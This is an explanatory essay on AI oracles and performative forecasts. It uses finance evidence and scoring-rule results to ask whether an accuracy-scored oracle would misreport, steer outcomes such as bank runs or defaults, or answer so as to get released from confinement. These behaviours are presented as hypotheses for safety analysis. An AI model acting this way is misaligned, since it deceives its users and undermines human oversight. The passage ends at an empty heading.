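# What the market impact of published forecasts shows about the risk of manipulation by AI oracles

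## How a forecast can change its own outcome, and how the change is measured

An AI oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. People would often ask it about the future, so many of its answers would be forecasts. Suppose an oracle with a good record predicts that a $50 share will reach $55 by Friday, and investors respond by buying until the price reaches $55. The forecast has come true, but nobody can tell from the price alone whether the oracle foresaw the rise or caused it.

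Researchers proposed oracles as a safety measure, reasoning that a system that can only answer questions has few ways to do damage. But as Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) point out in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, even a perfectly confined oracle affects the world through its answers. Economists have data that partly show how large such effects can be. For decades they have measured how prices move when analysts change their recommendations, agencies change credit ratings and central banks publish their outlooks. These forecasters are people and institutions, not machines, but in both cases the forecast has its effect when readers act on a public statement.

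### Performative forecasts

A performative forecast is one whose publication changes the probability or the size of what it forecasts. It is self-fulfilling if publication makes it true or closer to true, and self-defeating if publication makes it less true. The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language. Someone who says "I apologize" is making an apology, not describing one, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the use of the word in machine learning back to such utterances.

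*Capital Markets and Oracles* (Levmore, 2026) gives everyday examples of both. When the Federal Reserve predicts a recession, firms build fewer factories and a recession becomes more likely. When a teacher warns a student that she will probably fail an exam, she may study harder and pass, making the teacher look like a poor judge. Kehrenberg and colleagues add the example of a navigation system that sends so many drivers down the fastest road that it is no longer the fastest.

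*Model-based and empirical analyses of stochastic fluctuations in economy and finance* (2024) quotes the sociologist Robert Merton's narrower definition of a "self-fulfilling prophecy" as a false belief that becomes true through the behaviour it provokes. The wider sense is more useful here, because a forecast can also make an already likely outcome more likely. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), a paper on prediction markets (where people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs), rightly claims only that a public price can change behaviour in ways that raise an outcome's probability, not that pricing an outcome makes it happen.

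*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) cites Oskar Morgenstern's 1928 thesis, which held that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because public predictions can negate themselves. *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts the reply made in 1954 by Grunberg and Modigliani, who wrote about prices, and Simon, who wrote about elections. They argued that a forecaster can in principle allow for people's reaction to the forecast and publish a number that equals the outcome it causes.

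### The response slope and the fixed point

A straight line is enough to show how. Let x be the published forecast and y the outcome, and write

y = m + bx

Here m is the outcome that would follow if the forecaster published a forecast of zero, and b, the response slope, is how much the outcome changes for each unit of change in the forecast. If b is zero, the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. A higher forecast raises the outcome if b is positive and lowers it if b is negative.

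The forecaster of 1954 wants the published forecast, x, to equal y, the outcome they expect once x is public. Setting y = x gives x = m + bx, so x = m/(1 − b). This value of x is called the fixed point.

Armstrong and O'Rourke built a small simulation that fits the line exactly. Their program forecasts the profits of fictional companies, and because investors and consumers read the forecasts, each company's profit is 70% of what it would have been without a published forecast, plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would have earned 6 without one, m is 4.2 and b is 0.6. A forecast of 6 produces a profit of 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8, so a forecast that would have been exactly right if kept private is wrong once it is published. Revising the forecast to 7.8 produces 8.88, and revising again produces about 9.53. Each revision closes 40% of the remaining gap, and the sequence settles at 4.2/0.4 =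 10.5. A forecast of 10.5 comes true, although the company would have earned only 6 if no forecast had been published.

The example also shows that a positive slope does not necessarily make a forecast self-fulfilling. The slope is 0.6 throughout, but publishing a forecast of 6 makes it wrong, while publishing a forecast of 10.5 makes it come true.

The slope alone also doesn't determine how far the fixed point is from the undisturbed outcome. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) uses a different line, with slope α, in which the probability of an event after publication is α times the forecast plus (1 − α) times the original probability. If the original probability is 30% and α is 0.6, a forecast of 80% raises the probability to 60%. But the fixed point is still 30%, so a forecaster who aims only to match the probability that results from the forecast leaves the original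 probability unchanged. In the profit simulation, which has the same slope, the fixed point is 75% above the undisturbed outcome because m is different.

There is also a fixed point when the slope is negative. Suppose the journey time on a road is 45 minutes minus half the forecast time, because a shorter forecast attracts more drivers. A forecast of 20 minutes then produces a journey of 35 minutes. The forecast matches the journey time at the fixed point, which is 45/1.5 = 30 minutes.

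When b lies between −1 and 1, repeated revision converges on the fixed point, as it did with the profits. Outside that range, each revision lands farther from it. Real responses need not be straight lines, and a curve can cross the line y = x more than once, with a fixed point at each crossing. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) describe a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. In their invented response curve, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all fixed points. An AI that reported any of the three would be accurate, but depositors would much prefer 10%. The researchers also note that there is only one fixed point if the slope stays below 1 in size everywhere, so the size of real slopes matters.

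### How an event study works

Nobody can observe what a price would have been without a forecast, so economists estimate it. Their standard method is the event study, and *Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (MacKinlay, 1997) explains it step by step. In an invented example, an oracle announces on a Monday that a share will rise by 10%, and an economist wants to know how the announcement affected the price.

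She begins with an estimation window, a stretch of ordinary trading before the event; 120 trading days would do. Over those days she fits the market model, which relates the share's daily return (its percentage change in price, counting any dividend) to the return on the market as a whole:

share's return = α + β × market's return + noise

Here α is the share's average drift, unrelated to the α in the forecasting model above, and β is the share's sensitivity to the market. Suppose the fit gives α = 0.05%, β = 1.2, and noise with a standard deviation of 1.5% a day. She excludes the announcement from the window used for the fit because a jump caused by the event would distort her estimate of the share's normal returns.

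Next she chooses Monday and Tuesday as the event window, since an announcement made after the market closes on Monday shows up in prices only on Tuesday. For each day, the fitted line gives a normal return, the move she would expect from the market's behaviour alone. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the normal return.

| Day | Market's return | Share's return | Normal return | Abnormal return |
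|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00% | 4.25% | 1.25% | 3.00% |
| Tuesday | −0.50% | −0.05% | −0.55% | 0.50% |

On Tuesday the share fell slightly, but less than expected given the market's drop, so the abnormal return is positive. The abnormal returns for the two days add up to a cumulative abnormal return of 3.5%.

The last step is to test whether ordinary noise could have produced a return this large. Noise of 1.5% a day amounts to √2 × 1.5%, or about 2.1%, over two days. The cumulative return of 3.5% is 1.65 times that, which is below the usual threshold of 1.96, so it is not statistically distinguishable from noise. *When are Analyst Recommendation Changes Influential?* (Loh and Stulz, 2010) applies the same threshold to single recommendations by stock analysts.

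Averaging over many announcements reduces the noise. If the economist had 100 such announcements, about different companies on different dates, with the same average of 3.5%, the standard error of the average would be a tenth as large and the ratio would be 16.5. MacKinlay sorted 600 quarterly earnings announcements from the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index according to whether earnings beat analysts' forecasts, and averaged the returns in each group. On the day of a good-news announcement, the average abnormal return was 0.965%, with a standard error of 0.104%, a ratio of 9.28. The good-news shares had already gained about 1% in abnormal returns over the previous 20 days. Traders had learned part of the news early, so a study of the announcement day alone would have missed about half of the reaction.

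Averaging over many events does not remove the effect of other news if that news tends to arrive with the event. For example, analysts often change a recommendation just after a company reports its earnings. Loh and Stulz found an average two-day abnormal return of −3.55% for one-step downgrades, the most common kind. When they excluded dates around earnings reports and company guidance, and days when several analysts issued recommendations, the average shrank by more than half, to −1.56%.

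### Information and influence

Even if the economist has dealt with all that, and the 3.5% is due only to the oracle's announcement, she still does not know what kind of effect she has measured. Part of the reaction may be an information effect, due to true facts that the forecast reveals. The rest is an influence effect, due to the act of publishing the forecast, whatever facts it contains. The abnormal return is the sum of the two, because the economist compares the actual return with an estimate of what it would have been without the announcement, and the announcement contains both the facts and the forecast.

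The event study gives only one point on the response line, so it can't separate the effect of the oracle's number from the effect of the evidence published with it. Suppose the oracle forecasts a 10% rise and the evidence is a large new contract that traders had not heard about. The price then rises 3.5%. The contract alone might raise the price by 2.5%, with each percentage point in the forecast adding another 0.1 (m = 2.5, b = 0.1). Or the contract might have no effect and traders might simply follow the oracle, with each percentage point in the forecast adding 0.35 (m = 0, b = 0.35). Both explanations fit the 3.5% rise, but they imply different responses to other forecasts. If the oracle had forecast a 20% rise on the same evidence, the price would have risen by 4.5% under the first explanation and 7% under the second.

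Only influence bears on manipulation, for this reason. An oracle has no say over whether the contract exists, but it does determine the number. (It might also pick which true facts to disclose. An oracle that outputs a bare number has little room for that.)

Traders who see only a number cannot check whether facts support it. If they trust the source, they will react to an unfounded forecast much as they react to a well-founded one, at least at first. None of the reaction to an unfounded forecast reflects information, because there are no facts to reveal. The full 3.5% is therefore a rough guide to how far a false forecast from an equally trusted source could move the price in its first two days, even if honest forecasts from that source work mostly by revealing information. The reactions diverge later, once traders learn whether the facts support the forecast.

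To isolate a forecast's influence, a researcher needs the published forecast to change while the facts stay the same. *Price as Focal Point* notes that this is difficult in elections, because donors and journalists respond to polls, debates and party data at the same time as they respond to market odds. Separating out the effect of the odds would take a natural experiment, in which an accident shifts the published number for reasons unconnected with the candidates' prospects. Financial markets sometimes come close to providing one. Loh and Stulz describe the analyst Meredith Whitney's downgrade of Citigroup in November 2007, when the shares fell 6.9%, although other analysts had issued downgrades with similar content in the preceding weeks. In February 2026 a research firm called Citrini published a fictional account of an economic crisis in 2028, and Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know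 What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) reported that it may have been partly to blame for that week's fall in the market. The account reported no facts about 2028, but it may have contained arguments that investors had not considered. Markets also fall for many reasons at once, so neither episode gives a clean measurement.

### What the evidence has to settle

We can learn little about oracles from evidence on human forecasters unless it shows how large a forecast's influence is, whether it lasts, and whether it affects the outcome that the forecaster named.

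Duration is much harder to measure than size. In the invented study above, 100 announcements were plenty to detect a 3.5% effect over two days. Over 250 trading days, roughly a year, the noise in one share's cumulative return grows to about 24%, and the ratio for the same effect drops from 16.5 to about 1.5. Bias grows faster than noise. If the market model is wrong by 0.02% a day, the error is 0.04% after two days and 5% after a year, which is larger than the effect. Kothari and Warner (2006), in *Econometrics of Event Studies*, judge short-window methods quite reliable but see serious limitations in long-window ones. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu (2025), in *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies*, reach a similar conclusion by a different route and also warn about turbulent periods. They reworked a study of politically connected firms around the choice of a Treasury Secretary during the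 2008 crisis. When they used a portfolio of similar shares as the comparison, the large effect in the original study disappeared. A finding that an influence effect persisted for months, or that it faded, therefore deserves less confidence than a finding about its first two days.

Whether a forecast's influence reaches the outcome depends on what it predicts. A forecast of a share price acts on the price directly, because buying moves prices. A forecast of profits acts less directly, because investors who bid up a share give the company no money. Profits will change only if customers, lenders or staff also respond. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that they do, using a slope of 0.6 that they chose for a simulation rather than estimated from data. An event study of share prices cannot provide that estimate, because it measures only the effect on prices.

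Writers on oracles hold three views of how much a forecast's influence on its own outcome matters. The first, stated in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, is that an oracle scored on accuracy has an incentive to make the world more predictable through its answers, so it can use any influence it has to steer events. The second, for which Levmore provides much of the support, is that markets and audiences limit what a forecast can do. When the investor Warren Buffett buys a stock, other investors buy it too and the price rises, but it falls back if the company's earnings do not justify it. The third is that the size of the influence does not determine the risk. *Can’t we avoid this just by being careful about credit assignment?* argues this in terms of training: developers reward self-fulfilling prophecies if they train a model on forecasts that people read and acted on, but not if nobody sees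 those forecasts until the outcome is known.

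## The view that an oracle scored on accuracy will steer events

The most pessimistic version of this view comes from Armstrong and O'Rourke. They model an oracle that can give any of a long list of answers, at least one of which would lead its readers to release it from confinement. Release brings the highest possible reward, so an oracle that maximises reward gives that answer. They assume without evidence that such an answer exists and that the oracle has unlimited intelligence, because a design that is safe in the worst case should also be safe in easier ones.

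Rubi and Johannes make a more modest argument in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*. It assumes only that an oracle scores better when events are easier to predict, not that it escapes. In their example, a trusted oracle's stock market forecasts are self-fulfilling, whether it forecasts a rise or a fall. Either forecast would be accurate, so an oracle that maximises its expected score would choose the one that makes the market easier to predict. It could do this without wanting to deceive anyone and, in this example, without saying anything false.

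### Two ways to reduce an error

Suppose developers score an oracle by the squared error of its forecasts. The oracle announces x, and the outcome then varies around an average f(x) with standard deviation g(x), both of which may depend on the announcement. The expected squared error is

(x − f(x))² + g(x)²

The first term is the miss, the gap between the forecast and the average outcome that follows it. The second is the noise, which no forecaster can remove by knowing more. If forecasts don't affect outcomes, the noise is fixed and the oracle can only reduce the miss. If they do, the oracle can improve its score by reducing either. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues, 2025) derives the same split for yes-or-no events and describes it as a trade-off between error and uncertainty.

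An oracle's influence over events does not by itself give it a reason to steer them. If the average outcome is a linear function of the forecast and the noise is constant, the best forecast is the fixed point, where the forecast equals the average outcome. In the simulation of company profits, the average profit is 4.2 + 0.6x when the oracle forecasts x. The oracle would announce 10.5 and gain nothing by announcing a higher or lower number, even though its forecast has a large effect on the company.

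Now suppose that companies with high forecasts take bigger gambles, so that the standard deviation of profit is 20% of the forecast. The expected squared error becomes (0.4x − 4.2)² + (0.2x)². At the fixed point of 10.5, the error is 4.41, all of it due to the variance of profit. The error is lowest, at 3.53, when the forecast is 8.4 and the company earns 9.24 on average. An oracle scored on squared error would therefore announce a forecast below the average profit it leads to, because a lower forecast makes profit more predictable. The company would earn 1.26 less on average than at the fixed point.

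When a response curve has several fixed points, a forecast at any of them is right on average, so the oracle's expected score differs between them only because of noise. Suppose a share would settle around $40 with a standard deviation of $2 if the oracle announced $40, or around $60 with a standard deviation of $5 if it announced $60. The expected squared errors are 4 and 25, so the oracle scores better by announcing $40, which leaves shareholders with a third less on average than if it had announced $60. If the noise were the same at both prices, the score would give the oracle no reason to prefer either.

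### A yes-or-no forecast under the Brier score

If a forecast has any influence on the probability of a yes-or-no event, the noise can't stay constant. An event with probability q has variance q(1 − q), which is greatest at 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%, so the event becomes easier to predict as its probability moves toward either extreme.

The usual way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event has probability q, a report of p has an expected score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where the first term is again the miss and the second is the noise.

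Take a company that may default on its debts this year. Lenders who read a high forecast of default are less willing to refinance it, so the probability of default after a report of p is 0.3 + bp, where b is the response slope. With b = 0.2, the fixed point is 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. An oracle that reported 37.5% would be exactly right, with an expected penalty of 0.2344. To find the report with the lowest penalty, substitute q = 0.3 + bp into the formula:

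penalty = 0.3 + (b − 0.6)p + (1 − 2b)p²

For b = 0.2, the expected penalty is lowest, at 0.2333, when the oracle reports p = 0.333. The probability of default is then 0.367. The oracle does best by reporting less than it expects because the low report moves the probability of default slightly further from 50%.

| Slope b | Fixed point | Best report | Probability after best report | Penalty at fixed point | Penalty at best report |
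|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.333 | 0.313 | 0.331 | 0.2222 | 0.2219 |
| 0.2 | 0.375 | 0.333 | 0.367 | 0.2344 | 0.2333 |
| 0.4 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |
| 0.45 | 0.545 | 0.750 | 0.638 | 0.2479 | 0.2438 |
| 0.5 | 0.600 | 1.000 | 0.800 | 0.2400 | 0.2000 |

At low slopes the distortion is slight, and in this example it helps the company. At b = 0.5, the oracle minimizes its expected penalty by reporting that default is certain. The honest forecast would have been 60%, but reporting certainty raises the probability of default to 80% and cuts the oracle's expected penalty by a sixth.

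The change is abrupt because moving the report has two opposing effects. If the oracle moves its report away from the fixed point by d, the miss grows to (1 − b)d and the probability of the event shifts by bd. At slopes below 0.5, the growing miss eventually outweighs what the oracle gains from a more predictable event, but at slopes of 0.5 or more it never does. The general formula of Tsoy and colleagues shows that, for any straight-line response with a slope of 0.5 or more, no report scores better than the better of 0% and 100%, wherever the fixed point lies.

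Their formula also covers self-defeating forecasts, where the slope is negative. The oracle then moves its report towards 50%, because a bold forecast would provoke a reaction that made the event less predictable. They compare the oracle with a naive forecaster who repeats the last observed probability and ignores the reaction. When the slope is negative and the system starts in equilibrium, the naive forecaster makes larger errors and shifts the event further than the oracle does. So the case for worrying about accuracy as a goal rests mainly on forecasts that push events in the direction they predict.

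### Why no scoring rule guarantees honesty

The Brier score is one of many proper scoring rules. Under a proper rule, when the forecast can't affect the outcome, no dishonest report scores better on average than an honest one. The rule is strictly proper if every dishonest report scores worse on average. One might hope that some other strictly proper rule would keep the oracle honest even when people react to its forecast.

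Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper scoring rule gives an honest report the highest score in every case. For any such rule and any fixed point strictly between 0% and 100%, they construct a response curve with a slope below 1 everywhere, and with no other fixed point, on which a dishonest report scores higher. The proof starts from a world in which every forecast makes itself exactly true, so every report is honest. Under a strictly proper rule, the expected score for honest reports, plotted against the probability, is a curve that bends upwards, so for any probability strictly between 0% and 100% there is another that earns more. They then weaken people's response slightly, so that only one forecast, say 40%, still comes exactly true. This also changes the scores slightly, but if the weakening is small enough, the report that used to beat 40% still beats it, although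 it is no longer honest.

A contrived counterexample would matter little if honesty were the usual result. But a further theorem in the same paper shows that if nature draws a smooth response curve at random from a broad family, the chance that the best report is also honest is zero, leaving aside reports of 0% and 100%. The Brier score shows why. Setting the slope of the expected penalty to zero gives

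p − q = b(p − 1/2)

where b is now the slope of the response curve at p. The miss is the slope multiplied by the report's distance from 50%. It vanishes only if people don't respond to small changes in the forecast, or if the best report happens to be exactly 50%. The row for b = 0.4 in the table is such a coincidence.

The same equation limits the damage. A probability is never more than 0.5 away from 50%, so the miss is at most half the slope. For the logarithmic score, which developers use to train language models, the limit is about 0.22 times the slope. If the slope is 0.05, an oracle maximising its Brier score misreports by at most 2.5 percentage points, and it shifts the probability of the event by little more than a tenth of a point compared with an honest forecast. The theorem says that an incentive to misreport almost always exists, but it doesn't say that the incentive is large.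 (For yes-or-no questions, special scoring rules can shrink the error as far as one likes. With three or more outcomes they can't.)

Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated how large the errors might be. They generated 1,000 random straight-line responses for a question with five possible outcomes, and dropped 52 because the computation took more than two minutes. In the other 948, the report that maximised a version of the Brier score differed from the resulting probabilities by 0.100 on average, and by more than 0.138 in a quarter of cases. Each error is the square root of the sum of the squared gaps for the five outcomes, so an error of 0.1 could mean two of the probabilities are each wrong by about seven percentage points.

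Those are large errors, but they come from an oracle with a great deal of influence. The line that the researchers fitted to their results implies an average slope of about 0.56. Like the 0.6 assumed for company profits, this is not an estimate of how people respond to real forecasts. In the simulation, the error also correlated less strongly with the slope (0.31) than with the fixed point's distance from an even spread across the five outcomes (0.41).

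Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, show that an oracle scored on accuracy still has an incentive to steer events when a user asks for conditional forecasts of what would happen under each available option and then chooses between them. This holds even when the forecast affects the outcome only by affecting that choice, so that the right answer for each option doesn't depend on what the oracle says. They adapt an example in which one option succeeds half the time and the other a quarter of the time, and the user picks whichever has the higher forecast. If the oracle reports both chances correctly, the user picks the better option and the oracle's expected Brier penalty is 0.25. If it reports 20% for the better option and 25% for the worse one, the user picks the worse one and the expected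 penalty falls to about 0.19.

The user's chance of success has halved, but the record contains no error, because the forecast for the chosen option was correct and nobody tests the false one. Boeken and colleagues give a traffic version in which a forecaster who finds Route A hard to predict announces a terrible jam there, and then scores well on the easier Route B. They prove that, under mild conditions, no ordinary scoring rule guarantees a correct forecast even for the option the user chooses. The example assumes the user always takes the option with the higher forecast, so a small false difference is enough to reverse the decision. A user who also consulted other sources would be harder to steer.

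### Steering across a series of forecasts

Developers could try scoring each forecast before anyone has had time to react to it. Tsoy and colleagues show that this works if the oracle tries to maximize the accuracy of one forecast at a time. The forecast then can't influence the outcome it is scored against, so the oracle expects to score best by reporting what it believes.

An oracle can gain by publishing a false forecast if its goal is its total accuracy over several forecasts. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening in each of two periods, and the second score counts for 90% as much as the first. Suppose also that people react to the first forecast, so that each percentage point by which it exceeds 60% raises the event's probability in the second period by half a point. By the paper's formula, the best first forecast is 65.8%, even though the oracle has correctly estimated the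 current probability at 60%. The false forecast slightly worsens the expected first score, but it raises the next period's probability to 62.9%, which is further from 50% and so easier to predict.

Rubi and Johannes describe broader versions of the same incentive. An oracle that maximises the total points it will ever earn benefits from a rapid stream of easy questions, while one that minimises its total error benefits if people stop asking. Either could shape its answers to influence what people ask next. An oracle might also use later answers to make its earlier forecasts come true. If it predicted on Monday that a share would reach $55 by Friday, and an investor asks on Wednesday whether to buy, answering yes would help push the price towards $55.

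They think many training procedures could plausibly produce an oracle that optimizes only its current answer, which would be much safer than the alternative. They also say that nobody knows how to make that result more likely, and that current methods can't confirm whether training has produced it.

### How bad an accurate forecast can be

An oracle that always reported a fixed point would be honest, but its forecasts could still do great harm, because a fixed point may be very different from what would have happened without the forecast.

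Suppose an oracle forecasts the share of households that will stockpile fuel, and the actual share always turns out one percentage point higher than the forecast, up to the limit of 100%. A forecast of 5% produces 6%, and a forecast of 50% produces 51%, so only a forecast of 100% is accurate. If the actual share were always one point lower instead, down to 0%, only a forecast of 0% would be accurate. Both results hold whether 3% or 30% of households would have stockpiled without a forecast. A two-point change in how people react therefore moves the accurate forecast from one end of the scale to the other.

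Such cases need a slope of about 1 over the whole range, which is probably rare. Most households have nowhere to store much fuel and have other things to spend their money on. More generally, resources, habits and other sources of information keep most outcomes close to where they would have been without the forecast. The outcomes that a forecast can easily change are often ones that could already have gone either way.

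The reassurance is weaker when a forecast leads people to do something they would not otherwise have considered. For example, the owner of a small, steadily profitable firm might ask a trusted oracle for next year's profit. If it answers zero, she may conclude that it has foreseen a disaster and close the firm, which makes the answer true. If it answers twenty times the usual profit, she may look for the one project that could earn that much and put all the firm's money into it. Either forecast could be accurate, but both are far from the profit she would have made if she hadn't asked. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider questions of this type the worst to ask an oracle whose answers people will read, because it can make an unlikely outcome likely just by predicting it.

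The bank-run example from Oesterheld and colleagues, with fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%, shows how little protection comes from scoring an oracle on accuracy. Honest forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same expected Brier penalty, 0.09, so the score gives the oracle no reason to prefer a calm bank to a panic. An AI that simply maximised its score would do worse for depositors. On their invented curve, its best report is 100%, which gives the run a 94.6% chance of happening and lowers the expected penalty to 0.054. The best report at the calm end is about 3%, with an expected penalty of 0.078.

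The AI can cause the run even without an incentive to steer. Suppose the newspaper's AI revises each forecast towards the probability that followed the last one. The outcome then depends on where it happens to start. If it starts anywhere below 60%, it settles at 10%, but if it starts at 65%, each forecast alarms enough depositors to justify a higher one, and it settles at 90%.

Rubi and Johannes argue that because human life is hard to predict, the most predictable futures may be ones in which people are dead or under the control of a hostile AI. They also give a reason to think that fixed points will often be less alarming. If an oracle forecasts that people will do something and regret it, they won't do it, and the forecast fails. A forecast that stays accurate after publication therefore tends to look good to those who act on it. But this protection is partial, because people may not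 see that their own actions cause the harm, and sometimes each person is better off joining in. An investor who expects a crash, for example, is better off selling, even though everyone selling causes the crash.

### Whether an oracle could learn to steer

The oracle described so far knows how people respond to its forecasts and uses that knowledge to maximise its score. A real system would have to learn to do this, and its developers might train it only on past events, which its forecasts could not have affected. If they did, training would never have rewarded it for influencing events, so it is not obvious why it would start doing so once it was in use.

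Rubi and Johannes answer that the training data don't determine whether an oracle will steer events. On past events, an oracle that reports the probabilities it expects gets the same score as one that reports whatever will maximise its expected score. So does an oracle that forecasts what would happen if nobody heard its answer. They behave differently only once people read the forecasts, and by then training is over. Developers therefore can't use an oracle's training record to rule out steering. This doesn't make steering likely, and they give a reason to expect honesty. An oracle that maximises its score has to estimate the probabilities first and then calculate what to report, and during training the extra calculation doesn't improve its score.

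Developers would need to keep training an oracle on new data to keep it up to date, and that data would include outcomes that its own forecasts had affected. What the oracle learned from those outcomes would depend on the training method, and Oesterheld and colleagues compare several. Ordinary gradient training moves each forecast towards the result that occurred, without accounting for the forecast's effect on that result. In the default example with a slope of 0.5, a forecast of 50% leads to a 55% chance of default, so training raises the forecast on average until it reaches the fixed point of 60%, where it matches the chance of default. The oracle ends up honest, although its forecasts still affect events.

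Trial and error has a different result because it compares the scores that different forecasts earn, including whatever they earned by changing the outcome. A forecast of 60% has an average penalty of 0.24 and a forecast of 100% has one of 0.20, so the training settles on 100%. Some forms of reinforcement learning, in which a system becomes more likely to repeat outputs that scored well, work this way, as does a search that tries many training settings and keeps the version with the best accumulated score. Developers could therefore reward steering unintentionally if they trained every version by the ordinary method but kept the one with the best record in use. Only a counterfactual oracle, scored solely on forecasts that nobody saw, would escape this. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) agrees that choosing between versions by their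 errors after deployment would create pressure to steer the world, and its own design forbids this kind of selection.

How quickly trial and error could find the advantage depends on the slope. In the default example with a slope of 0.5, the false certainty lowers the average penalty by 0.04. Individual results vary widely, so it would take about 400 forecasts of each kind, on separate companies, to make that difference twice its standard error. With a slope of 0.2, the advantage is only 0.001, and the same test would take roughly 150,000 forecasts of each kind. An oracle that could work out people's response by reasoning would not need those trials, but with a slope of 0.2, steering would reduce its penalty by less than 0.5%.

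## The view that markets and audiences limit what a forecast can do

An oracle gains much by steering only if people respond strongly to its forecasts and keep responding until the outcome that decides its score. Economists have long had reason to doubt that people will do so in financial markets, because when a share's price moves away from its value, other traders can profit by pushing it back, which is loosely called arbitrage.

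Suppose a company's future earnings justify a share price of $50. An oracle forecasts $55 without grounds, and its readers buy until the price reaches $53. A trader who has studied the accounts can borrow shares, sell them at $53 and buy them back later at $50, earning $3 on each. Her selling pushes the price down. The further the price is from $50, the more she and others like her stand to earn, so a bigger error should attract a bigger correction. If so, a false forecast moves the price only temporarily and leaves a miss on the oracle's record.

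But arbitrage removes an oracle's reward for steering a price only if traders correct the price before the forecast date. If the forecast is for Friday and the correction takes a month, the oracle will be scored on the distorted price.

### How quickly traders undo a push

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) directly tested how quickly markets correct a manipulated price in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* They chose 817 yes-or-no questions on Manifold, a prediction market site whose users traded in play money that they could turn into donations to charity. In a random third of the markets, they bought "yes" shares until the price, which traders read as a probability, had risen by 5 percentage points. They pushed the price down by 5 points in another third and left the rest alone. Because they chose the direction at random, their bets contained no information about the events, so the gap that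 remained between the groups measures only the influence of the bets.

The gap between the raised and lowered markets began at 10 points. It was about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days, so traders had undone a quarter of the push in the first week and 44% of it in two months. Markets with at least the median number of traders undid 33% in a week, against 17% in the others. Where the forecasting site Metaculus carried the same question, and traders could compare the price with an outside estimate, they undid 47% in a week, against 23% elsewhere. (Only 9% of the questions were on Metaculus, so that difference is not firmly established.)

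In the researchers' model, the push lasts because traders treat the price as evidence and move their beliefs towards it. The researchers contrast their result with an earlier experiment by Colin Camerer, who placed random bets on racehorses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later. The effect on the odds vanished within about 20 minutes. Races are frequent, and the bettors probably agreed more closely about what the odds should be.

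The Manifold markets were small, with 27 traders each on average, and no push cost more than about $2, so nobody stood to gain much by correcting one. In a follow-up with 110 markets that paid out in dollars, prices also came only part of the way back within a week. Rasooly and Rozzi expect a push of the same size to last longer in a very large market, because undoing it would cost more and an expensive bet looks better informed, but nobody has tested this. In one respect the experiment probably understates an oracle's influence, since a small bet by a stranger has much less authority than a forecast from a source with a good record.

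### Why traders can't always wait

Even a trader who knows an asset's true value may be unable to act on it. Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, imagine two identical contracts for German government bonds, one priced at 240,000 marks in London and the other at 245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader buys the cheaper one, sells the more expensive one and deposits 6,500 marks with the exchanges as security. If both prices move to 242,500, she makes 5,000 marks. But if the Frankfurt price first rises to 250,000, she has to pay that exchange 5,000 marks at once, even though her potential profit is now larger. If she can't find the money, she must close the trade at a loss.

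Most professional arbitrageurs also trade with other people's money. Their clients often don't understand the strategy, so when the price moves against the trade, they see only a loss and may withdraw their funds.

Some invented numbers show how this works in the paper's model. A share is worth $100, but an oracle's unfounded pessimistic forecast lowers what ordinary investors will pay to $80. Arbitrageurs have $10 per share to invest and spend it all, which raises the price to $90. The oracle then issues a more pessimistic forecast, and ordinary investors will pay only $70. If the arbitrageurs' clients leave their money invested, the price falls to $78.75. If the clients withdraw $2 for every dollar the arbitrageurs lose, the price falls to $75, and the arbitrageurs have only $5 per share left. With these withdrawals, the arbitrageurs offset half of the first shock but only a sixth of the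 larger one. So a bigger error doesn't always lead to a bigger correction, and an oracle that forecasts repeatedly could drain the funds of the traders who bet against it.

### Levmore's oracle

Levmore's essay of April 2026 applies similar reasoning to a forecaster whom the whole market watches. His main example is Buffett, whose purchases produce a "Buffett bump". If Buffett buys a stock at $30 and the price rises to $33, Levmore argues that other investors may still have reason to buy, because Buffett probably expects a gain of more than 10% and picked this company over many others. Similarly, a car buyer learns something from the model that Avis chooses for its rental fleet, even though Avis pays less for each car.

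Buffett's followers had good reason to trust him. In *Imitation is the Sincerest Form of Flattery*, Martin and Puthenpurackal (2008) found that the share portfolio of his company, Berkshire Hathaway, beat the S&P 500 index of large American companies by an average of 11.14 percentage points a year from 1976 to 2006. At least part of a typical bump is therefore probably an information effect.

If Buffett is wrong about a company, the price may take months to fall back. Levmore adds that arbitrage may not correct it sooner, because an investor who knows that Buffett is wrong might still buy, planning to sell before the company reports poor earnings. Until then, her purchase would help keep the price too high. Buffett has a reason to be careful because he would lose money and some of his reputation, whereas an oracle that only answers questions has no money at stake.

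The essay's most original case is a forecast that defeats itself. Private equity firms raise money to invest in companies whose shares mostly don't trade on public markets. Suppose Buffett announces that he avoids private equity because it is risky and overvalued. Other investors follow him and withdraw money, so the firms put what remains into their best prospects. Say a firm previously had enough money for ten equally large investments, with expected returns of 20%, 18% and so on down to 2%, for an average of 11%. With half the money, it funds only the best five and the average rises to 16%, so Buffett's forecast looks wrong because investors acted on it.

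The forecast has also taken funding away from five companies that were expected to make a profit. A self-defeating forecast can be very influential, so a forecast's failure doesn't show that it was harmless. Self-negation also depends on private equity firms being able to tell good prospects from bad ones. Levmore concedes that such theories are hard to test, and he attributes the recent decline in private equity returns to the industry's growth, not to self-negation.

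### Whether investors learn to allow for an oracle

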